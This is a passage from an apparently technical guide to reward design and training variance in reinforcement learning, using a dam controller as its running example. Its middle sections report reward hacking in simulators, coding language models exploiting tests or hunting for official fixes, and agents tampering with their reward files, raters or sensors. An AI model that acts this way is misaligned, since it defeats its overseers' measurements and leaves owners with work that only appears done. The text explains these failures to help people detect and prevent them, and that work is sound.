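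The scheme puts more emphasis on attackers. Someone who feeds the dam's controller false water-level readings is an outside source of uncertainty, but unlike the weather, they can study the controller and look for the readings that do the most harm. A model based on last year's sensor errors would not account for readings chosen this way.

Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a class of *mixed* vulnerabilities, in which outside pressure exploits or accelerates an internal weakness. The Abrams tanks that clogged with desert sand are an example. At the dam, a storm might wash silt into a gate whose seal is already worn. The table lists the inflow and the gate wear in separate rows, so an engineer who assesses them separately could judge each tolerable and miss the damage they do together. A mixed entry needs two responses, because the firm can fit a tougher seal but can only prepare for the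 storm. The engineer can link the two rows and test the worn gate under storm conditions.

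## Errors in the reward

An error in the reward function is endogenous, and the firm automating the dam can fix it by editing a line of code, but the error is hard to notice. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation controllers, notes that a learning agent maximizes the reward exactly as written. If the formula differs from what the dam's owner wants, better training can take the policy further from the owner's goal.

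### Two weights at the dam

Suppose the reward function subtracts *w* for each unit of water spilled over the dam and *c* for each unit released beyond demand. On the three-day trace used earlier, releasing 20 units a day spills 10 units, for a penalty of 10*w*. Releasing 30 a day spills nothing but sends 30 surplus units downstream, for a penalty of 30*c*. The penalties are equal when *w*/*c* = 3. Releasing 20 units a day scores better below that ratio, and releasing 30 scores better above it. If an engineer sets *c* = 1, the choice between *w* = 2 and *w* = 4 therefore changes which release scores better, even though neither value looks wrong.

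The threshold of 3 applies if the river is certain to bring 50 units on the third day. Suppose it brings 50 with probability *q* and otherwise brings 10. Releasing 20 a day now has an expected penalty of 10*wq*, while the penalty for releasing 30 is still 30*c*, so the threshold for *w*/*c* becomes 3/*q*. If the large inflow has a one-in-ten chance, *w* must be more than 30 times *c* for the larger release to be worthwhile. The engineer therefore has to know something about the inflow to predict the effect of the weights.

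The set of available policies also matters. Releasing 25 a day spills nothing on the original trace and incurs a penalty of 15*c*. It is better than releasing 30 whatever the weights are, and better than releasing 20 when *w*/*c* exceeds 1.5.

Realistic dam rewards have more weights to set. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a reservoir whose reward has five weighted components, including penalties for overflow, for a very low water level and for releasing more than the demand. The user chooses the weights to suit the reservoir, and they may not suit another one. *PIRS* (2026), a paper on energy management in buildings, cites a survey which found that most reward designs for heating and cooling rarely transfer between building types or climates.

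### How a reward goes wrong

A reward can also omit something that matters, even if its weights are right. The two terms above don't cover gate wear, so a policy that wears the gates out quickly scores as well as a gentler one that spills and releases the same amounts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes such an omission as implicit indifference. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for the vase but may not be able to list everything breakable in the room.

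The same omission causes problems in real equipment. According to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), learned controllers in buildings often switch settings rapidly for very small gains, which wears out valves and dampers. The paper adds a penalty that grows with the difference between consecutive actions. It tries both the plain difference and a logarithmic version, which is more tolerant of an occasional large adjustment. The penalty needs its own weight, which the designer could also set incorrectly.

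A reward can also count the right outcomes over too short a period. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a plant that pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. The reward each hour is the immediate trading revenue, but an action's profitability also depends on the value of saving water for later. A controller that maximized only the coming hour's revenue would never buy power to pump, and at full flow it would empty a half-full reservoir in under three hours.

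Learning algorithms usually account for rewards more than one step ahead, but many multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. With daily steps and γ = 0.9, a water shortage 30 days away counts about 4% as much as one today.

A fixed end date causes a similar problem, because water left in the reservoir on the last day earns nothing. On the three-day trace, releasing 20 units a day leaves 80 units, while releasing 30 leaves 60. If each stored unit is worth *v*, the larger release is better only when *w* > 3*c* + 2*v*. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) includes an estimated value for stored water, in dollars per million cubic meters.

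#### Shaping terms

Designers often add a *shaping term*, a reward for behavior that usually leads to success, because an algorithm learns slowly when the real reward is rare. Suppose the dam's engineer adds a bonus for every day that ends with the level between 55 and 65 units. Releasing 30 a day earns the bonus twice on the trace, and releasing 20 earns it once. The bonus therefore favors the larger release even if the owner doesn't care about the level.

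*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving. For example, rewards encouraged cars to stay near the center of the lane or penalized lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

One form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called a potential, and changes the reward *r* for a step from *s* to *s′* into:

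r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. In an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of outcomes in endless runs unchanged if the runs have the same distribution of starting states. In a run that stops, the potential of the last state also remains unless the designer sets it to zero.

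Deliberately altering the reward can help the designer. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) distinguishes the reward that guides the learning algorithm from the one the designer uses to judge the result. For example, a limited chess program might win more games if it also earned reward for taking the opponent's queen, but the designer would still judge it by games won. Knox and colleagues found no such separation in the eight shaped rewards they examined closely, which made it hard to tell whether bad driving came from the reward or from the learning.

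### Defining reward hacking

The remaining error involves a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. A proxy may follow the goal closely under ordinary behavior but diverge from it once an algorithm optimizes for the proxy. *Reward hacking* usually means that a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the goal. Knox and colleagues object to the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when the agent has correctly optimized a flawed formula.

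Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if a change of policy can improve the proxy score while making the true result worse. Suppose the dam's owner would set *w*/*c* at 5, but the engineer codes 2. In the code, releasing 20 units a day costs 20*c* and releasing 30 costs 30*c*. By the owner's weights, the costs are 50*c* and 30*c*. The pair is hackable because switching from 30 units to 20 lowers the coded cost but raises the true one.

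Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this reward but is worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, though the owner prefers the second. But safe cases are rare. If every possible policy is considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same score.

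This definition is strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a *base policy*, such as how operators run the dam today, and requires the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A trained policy that releases 20 units a day because of the miscoded weights would be hacking if the operators now release 30, but not if they already release 20, because the true reward would be no lower than before.

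### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of these errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulators of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. For each flawed reward, they trained policies using neural networks of very different sizes and scored them on a true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of those five the fall was sudden.

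In one traffic task, a learned controller drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward used average speed. Controllers with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the merging car was stuck.

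In the epidemic task, the reward covered health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see many infections, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this result as a failure because such restrictions could cause unrest, though a government more willing to accept unrest might call it a success.

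In the insulin task, the reward measured a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true goal was to keep the total cost low. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost of treatment rose.

Three of the four rewards that measured the wrong quantities lowered the true result, compared with only one of the four that had a wrong weight. The researchers picked the errors by hand, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that a designer should check what the reward measures before fine-tuning the weights. In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even where hacking occurred, so correlation was a poor safeguard.

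Laidlaw and colleagues tested a remedy in three of the same simulators. They penalized the policy for situations, or combinations of situation and action, that were rare under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
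| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. In the epidemic task, however, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, because it keeps the policy close to what people already do. The figures are also for whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward, which a designer in the field can't measure.

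### Rewards that tolerate crashes

Knox and colleagues examined driving rewards without training a controller. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation, seven scored the crashing car higher than the parked one.

They also worked out how much risk each reward tolerates. If *p* is the chance of a successful trip, driving and staying parked score equally when:

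G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here *G* is the total reward for a trip. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The equation gives *p* = 5/6, so driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To lower that threshold to one trip in a million, a crash would have to earn about −10 million.

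Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But a severe crash penalty can teach an algorithm never to drive, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

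All eight research groups that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only one algorithm and one length of training.

Newer rewards can cover more side effects but still not guarantee that they won't occur. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a traffic signal that controls entry to a highway. Its reward penalizes the queue on the ramp, which the average-speed reward in Pan and colleagues' merging task leaves out. It adds another penalty when the queue passes 90% of the ramp's capacity, with a weight of 20, compared with 2 for the next largest weight. The paper describes this as a soft penalty that discourages the ramp from overflowing but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

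### Language models that write code

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several open models on a task that allowed such exploits, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and then evaluated them on HumanEval, a separate coding test. One model's rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 afterwards. Another's rose from 0.03 to 0.17 in the reinforcement learning stage alone.

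Teaching a model good conduct beforehand may not prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models "character training" based on rules or values, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where they could cheat. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. On the hardest problems, nearly every model still tried to find the answer, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments that do leak answers, but this is an inference, because Gui tested models that were already trained. A dam controller that only sets how much water to release has far fewer shortcuts than a program that can search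 a computer's files.

### Checking a reward

The checks below start with the cheapest, which needs no training run.

#### Rank sample trajectories by hand

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The engineer collects several, asks the owner to rank them, and compares this ranking with the one the reward function produces. Muslimani and colleagues measure the agreement with a *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

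σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

*P* is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X₀* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y₀* is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose the dam's owner most prefers releasing 25 units a day, then 30, then 20. With *w* = 2 and *c* = 1, these releases have costs of 15, 30 and 20, respectively. The owner's ranking and the ranking by cost agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is 1/3, and the engineer knows something is wrong. Raising *w* to 4 brings the coefficient to 1.

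Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the method on 11 practitioners who set eight reward weights for a simulated Moon lander. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips with an expert's preferences, and six of them also saw the coefficient after every change to the weights. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both groups needed many adjustments, averaging 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it.

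This check fails when the sample lacks the behavior that matters. If nobody has ever seen a car stop on the ramp to keep traffic moving, no clip will show it. The ranking can also be too coarse. At the dam, every *w*/*c* above 3 gives a perfect coefficient, so the check can't distinguish 4 from 40. But when the large inflow has a one-in-ten chance, the best release is 20 units at a ratio of 4 and larger at a ratio of 40.

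#### Vary the weights

The engineer next retrains the policy with different weights and checks how much its behavior changes. If it hardly changes, the exact weights don't matter much. If a small change in the weights switches the dam from one pattern of releases to another, the owner should look at both patterns and choose.

The main difficulty is the number of training runs needed to compare weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the engineer can fix one of the five weights for the reservoir in *Gym4ReaL*. Trying three values for each of the other four still takes 81 training runs, before any repeats with different seeds. Good weights may also depend on the algorithm. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two learned controllers for a pumping station and gives them different weights, which it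 describes as calibration for each controller. Trying different weights also cannot show that the reward is missing a term.

If the controller must never break a limit, the engineer can enforce that limit with a rule instead of a weight in the reward. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a controller whose reward covers only temperature, while separate logic overrides any action that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, report that hard physical limits are often difficult to enforce with penalties in the reward. But a designer can get a rule wrong too, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that constraints merely shift the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints.

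#### Track outcomes that the reward omits

Before training, the engineer lists outcomes that matter but are missing from the reward, then records them in every test. At the dam, these could include gate movements, the lowest water level and sudden surges downstream. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, recording commute times would have revealed the stopped car immediately.

This check can't catch outcomes that nobody thought to record or that take too long to appear. A fish population might decline for several years before anyone notices. The engineer also has to repeat the check after every increase in network size or training time, because the true result can drop suddenly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that designers of general-purpose AI can't find the point of failure in advance.

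Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

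#### Learn the reward from people

Instead of adjusting weights by hand, the engineer can have a program fit the reward to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The usual model assumes that the chance of someone preferring the first trajectory depends on the difference in total reward:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

A difference of 2, for example, gives an 88% chance. The program adjusts the reward function until it predicts the recorded choices well.

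In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's reward formula and learn only a correction to it. They train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and use these preferences to adjust the reward before training again. The method discourages corrections where the original formula already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly. When the formula misranks a pair, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. By the end of tests in traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, it matched or beat every alternative they tried.

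A learned reward is still a proxy, so it can fail in the same way as a handwritten one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the insulin policy for longer on the repaired reward, its results eventually got worse. They also simulated the preferences from the known true reward, because collecting enough from experts would have been too expensive. Real dam operators would judge more slowly and less consistently, and only from what they could see in a recording.

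### Is the goal itself exogenous?

A critic could object to classing the reward as endogenous, because a reward is wrong only when it differs from what people want, and the firm doesn't control what people want.

As with the seepage rate and the simulator, the goal and the firm's error about it need to be treated separately. The owner's wishes are exogenous. The gap between those wishes and the reward formula is endogenous, because the firm can narrow it by asking questions, showing the owner sample runs and changing the formula's weights.

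Asking designers what they want won't always produce an answer because, as Sorg observes, they often don't fully understand their own preferences. Someone may realize that a car shouldn't drive on the shoulder only after watching it do so. People may also disagree. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. Farmers, anglers and downstream towns similarly have a stake in how a dam operates.

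Researchers disagree in this way about the insulin simulator. Pan and colleagues treat low cost as the true goal and a reward based only on health as the error, while Laidlaw and colleagues base the true reward on the patient's health and treat an emphasis on cost as the error. No experiment can settle which is right, so someone with the authority to speak for the patient has to decide. At the dam, that decision belongs to the owner or the regulator.

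Maier and colleagues go further and argue that misspecification is inevitable, because nobody can translate human intentions perfectly into a formula. Their subject is general-purpose AI, which has to handle a huge range of situations. A dam's owner doesn't need a perfect formula. To choose between releases of 20 and 30 units on the original trace, the owner only has to decide whether a spilled unit is more than three times as bad as a surplus one.

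### When the policy can alter the reward signal

In the cases so far, the policy exploited a formula it could not change. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *reward gaming* and use *reward tampering* for cases in which the agent changes the process that produces the reward. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

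Everitt and Hutter describe three ways an agent could tamper with its reward. It could change the reward function, for example if it had permission to edit the file containing *w* and *c*. If people's ratings update the reward, it could influence those people or stop them from giving feedback. It could also corrupt the measurements that the reward function uses. Suppose the dam's level sensor sits beside a gate, and opening the gate lowers the water around the sensor but not across the reservoir. If the reward includes a penalty for high readings, a policy could learn to open that gate just to lower the reading.

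The dam's sorting table lists the reward weights as action-independent, which is true only while the policy cannot affect them. The engineer can look for exceptions by drawing a causal diagram. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent can have an incentive to tamper with part of the reward process only if that part lies on a path from its actions to its reward. At the dam, the path runs from the gate through the sensor reading to the reward.

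The engineer can break this path in a simulator by calculating the reward from the true simulated level while giving the policy only the sensor reading. A controller that keeps learning at the real dam needs a separate gauge for the reward, placed where the gates don't disturb the water. Everitt and Hutter doubt that isolation would keep working against increasingly capable agents, and they propose changing the learning objective so that an agent gains nothing by tampering. Isolation is more realistic for a policy that only moves gates. Freezing the policy at deployment also prevents it from learning new ways to tamper, but it preserves any that the policy learned in training.

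## Variation caused by the learning algorithm

Even with a sound reward and an accurate simulator, two training runs can produce different controllers. This variation is endogenous, but the firm can't choose the result of a particular run, so it has to treat training as a process with a range of outcomes.

### Why runs differ

A policy network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that turn a water level into a release, so one network may begin by releasing a lot at every level and another by releasing very little. The program then tries random actions and learns from the results. If the network that releases a lot keeps the reservoir low early in training, it collects few records of a nearly full reservoir, and its next version will handle high water badly. A small early difference can grow in this way because the policy generates the data that update it, a closed loop described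 in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026).

The order of the data matters too, because many algorithms store past steps and draw a random batch of them for each update. Approximation error adds to the variation, because a network can only estimate the long-term reward of each action. Many algorithms update these estimates from earlier ones, which can spread a mistake from one state to others.

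The seed determines the random draws. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs on a simulated hovering task produced identical policies when they used the same seed, while the final scores of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of their mean. Fixing the seed doesn't always make runs identical, because graphics processors can introduce small differences. When it does, an engineer can replay a training run to investigate a fault, but the replay doesn't show how other runs would turn out.

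| Source of variation | What the designer sets | What the designer can only sample |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Their typical size | The actual numbers |
| Exploration | How much of it there is | Which actions the program tries, and when |
| Order of data | The size of each batch | Which records go into each batch |
| Approximation error | The size of the network, the amount of data | Where the errors fall |
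| Hyperparameters | All of them | Their effect on a new task |
| Code | All of it | Its effect on a new task |

Choosing a seed is a way of sampling, because nobody knows beforehand whether seed 7 will give a better controller than seed 8. This is true even though the designer types in the seed like a setting.

### Hyperparameters and code

*Hyperparameters* are the settings of the learning algorithm, such as the size of the network or the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) varied them on simulated robots, with five runs per setting. The algorithm PPO and an older one, TRPO, both try to limit how far each update changes the policy, but they responded in opposite ways to a larger network. On a one-legged hopping robot, changing from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400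 and 300 lowered PPO's score from 2,790 to 61 and raised TRPO's from 2,674 to 2,980.

It is also hard to know which settings to tune. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but which ones often changed with the dataset. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that settings can interact. An engineer who tunes them one at a time may therefore miss the best combination.

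Some influential choices appear only in the code. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in the standard PPO program that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. These include rescaling the reward, clipping extreme observations and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers ran PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, training at least 80 agents for each average score below.

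| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On every robot, the largest effect of the additions exceeded the largest effect of switching algorithms. Without the additions, PPO did worse than TRPO on the walker.

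One of the nine additions clips each step's reward to a preset range, often −10 to 10. If a program did this to the dam's raw reward, with a penalty of 5 for each spilled unit, the penalty for spilling 10 units in a day would be 10 instead of 50, the same as for spilling 2. The engineer could therefore write the right reward and still train the policy on a different one.

Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO with the same network size on a simulated running robot, and the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. A firm that records only a name such as "PPO" in its documents has therefore not identified its algorithm. It needs to record the program, its version and every setting, including unchanged defaults.

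### Evidence from repeated runs

In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). The difference is probably less surprising than that p-value implies, since ten runs can be divided into two fives in 126 ways and some will look extreme. But an engineer who trains only five times has just one such group and can't tell whether it is typical.

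In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew small samples from these runs to see how much a typical published result depended on luck. Published median scores, based on 5 to 20 runs, were often far from the value expected over many repetitions. One algorithm that had looked worse than another may have been better. Reliable comparisons of medians needed about 50 to 100 runs.

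*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on control tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and another common algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. In about two thirds of the cases, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scores followed a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and the cluster of failures lay more than one standard deviation from the mean.

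They therefore measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of scores. They compared four algorithms on the 21 tasks where all four had some success. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, the gap averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC. It was 17% for TD-MPC2 and 11% for TD-MPC, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. An engineer can thus reduce the spread by choosing a different algorithm, though TD-MPC still learned little on 17 of the 48 tasks in the wider comparison.

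Variation between seeds is not always large. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested four algorithms on robot navigation and manipulation tasks and found that the success rate typically had a standard deviation of only about 5 to 7 percentage points between seeds. These algorithms learned from a fixed set of recordings, which may explain the smaller spread, because an early mistake could not change the data that the policy learned from later.

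### Equal scores, different behavior

Two policies can earn the same score in different ways. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated runners trained with five random seeds all covered 98 to 101 meters in ten seconds. Their legs moved alike, but some had a pronounced, uneven arm swing. The paper suggests that the arms varied more because they contribute less to the reward.

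At the dam, one training run might produce a controller that releases a little extra water every day, while another produces one that waits until the reservoir is nearly full and then opens the gates wide. If both controllers avoid spilling on the training traces and release the same surplus, they score the same, but the second is riskier if a gate jams.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared policies trained with ten different random seeds on each of 18 control tasks. Policies with high scores often chose very different actions. The researchers then made each training run act more randomly wherever its two estimates of long-term reward disagreed, which kept it from settling early on one way of doing the task. This reduced the differences between policies about a hundredfold. At the strictest setting, scores fell by roughly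 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with another. Policies that behave consistently are easier to compare, but they can still all have the same flaw.

Variation between runs also complicates the advice to retrain with different reward weights. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward functions, using three seeds for each, and measured how far the models' actions depended on their stated reasoning. One reward gave results from −0.07 to 0.11, and the other from about 0.06 to 0.11. The results varied more between runs than between rewards. If a dam engineer compares two sets of weights with one run each, a difference in behavior may come from the seed rather than the weights.

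### How many runs to train

The answer depends on how rare a failure the engineer needs to detect. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

For *p* = 5%, ten runs have about a 60% chance of showing no failures, and an engineer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found that ten good runs of the DQN algorithm on a simple navigation task made it look better and more consistent than it was. They needed about 20 runs to get accurate confidence intervals and 30 to estimate the average well.

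*CRAX* (2026), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, measured how the number of training runs affects the uncertainty in the mean score. It ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

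Ten runs are a reasonable start for a small controller that trains in minutes. The engineer should settle the code, hyperparameters and seeds beforehand, then test every resulting policy on the same inflow traces and plot all the scores. If one or two scores are far below the rest, another 10 to 20 runs will show more accurately how often training fails. To compare two algorithms, the engineer can instead start from the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate the number of runs needed, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) does.

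A firm that needs only one good policy can manage with fewer runs. If one run in eight fails, the chance that three runs all fail is 1 in 512.

### Eight seeds

Suppose the dam firm trains with eight seeds and tests each policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores, in order, are 40, 86, 88, 89, 90, 90, 91 and 92.

The mean is 83.25, but no run scored close to that. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here it averages 88, 89, 90 and 90, which gives 89.25. This describes a typical successful run well, but it would be the same if the worst run had scored 0. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarizing many tasks at once, where a few very easy or very hard ones would otherwise dominate the average. For a single task, Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide the failures an engineer most needs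 to know about. In their tests, some DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every attempt.

The firm can calculate a confidence interval for the mean with a *bootstrap*. A computer draws eight scores at random from the list, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times and sorts the averages. The middle 95% form the interval, which runs from about 70.5 to 90.4. The more familiar interval based on Student's t-distribution runs from 68.6 to 97.9, so its upper end is higher than any score in the list. That method assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and the failed run doesn't fit one.

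The bootstrap can only resample the observed scores. Without the failed run, the other seven would give an interval of about 88 to 91, which would not show that training can fail. Both intervals also describe uncertainty about the mean, so they shrink as the firm adds runs, even though the spread between good and bad runs does not. A *tolerance interval* describes that spread by estimating the range that contains, say, 90% of all future runs, but it needs far more than eight runs to be useful.

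#### Deploying one policy

If the firm deploys one policy and freezes it, the relevant figure is that policy's own score on new tests, because neither average describes how that policy will perform at the dam. The firm discards the failed run and loses some computing time.

#### Retraining in the field

If the firm retrains from scratch every month and installs each new policy without checking it, the failed run matters a great deal. Over many months the average score would approach the mean, not the interquartile mean. If each training run has a one-in-eight chance of failing, the chance of at least one bad controller within a year is:

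1 − (7/8)^12 ≈ 80%

One failure in eight runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The firm should therefore report the number of failures and the lowest scores along with the mean.

An acceptance test makes retraining much safer. The firm sets a minimum score beforehand and keeps the old policy if the new one falls short. *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (2026) uses a similar safeguard with a different search method. In one of eight attempts to tune a robot's controller, no candidate passed the screening, so the robot used a fixed reference controller.

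A controller that learns continuously at the real dam is harder to protect, because it releases real water while its policy is still poor. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that a policy can get much worse after a period of successful learning. The final score would not show this, so the firm needs to examine scores throughout the run, including the worst period.

### Choosing the run to deploy

The highest of eight scores tends to exaggerate how good the chosen policy is, because that policy was probably lucky in its tests as well as good. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

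Suppose the firm tested each policy on 25 inflow traces, and a policy's score varies across traces with a standard deviation of 10. The average over 25 traces then has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points. If eight equally good policies each ran on their own set of traces, the highest average would exceed that policy's true level by about 2.8 points. In the example, the seven successful scores have a standard deviation of about 2, which test noise alone could produce, so the run that scored 92 may be no better than the one that scored 86.

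Resampling the same test results does not solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) simulated decision rules optimized with a predictive model and found large biases when the same model was used to evaluate them. Evaluating the rules with models trained on bootstrapped versions of the data often left much of the same bias.

A safer procedure uses separate traces for training, selection and final testing:

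1. Train every seed on the training traces and save the policy at regular intervals, because the last version may not be the best.
2. Run the saved policies on the selection traces, using the same traces for all of them so that a wet year affects every score.
3. Remove any policy that breaks a hard limit, and choose among the others.
4. Run the chosen policy once on the final traces, and report that score along with the number of policies it competed against.

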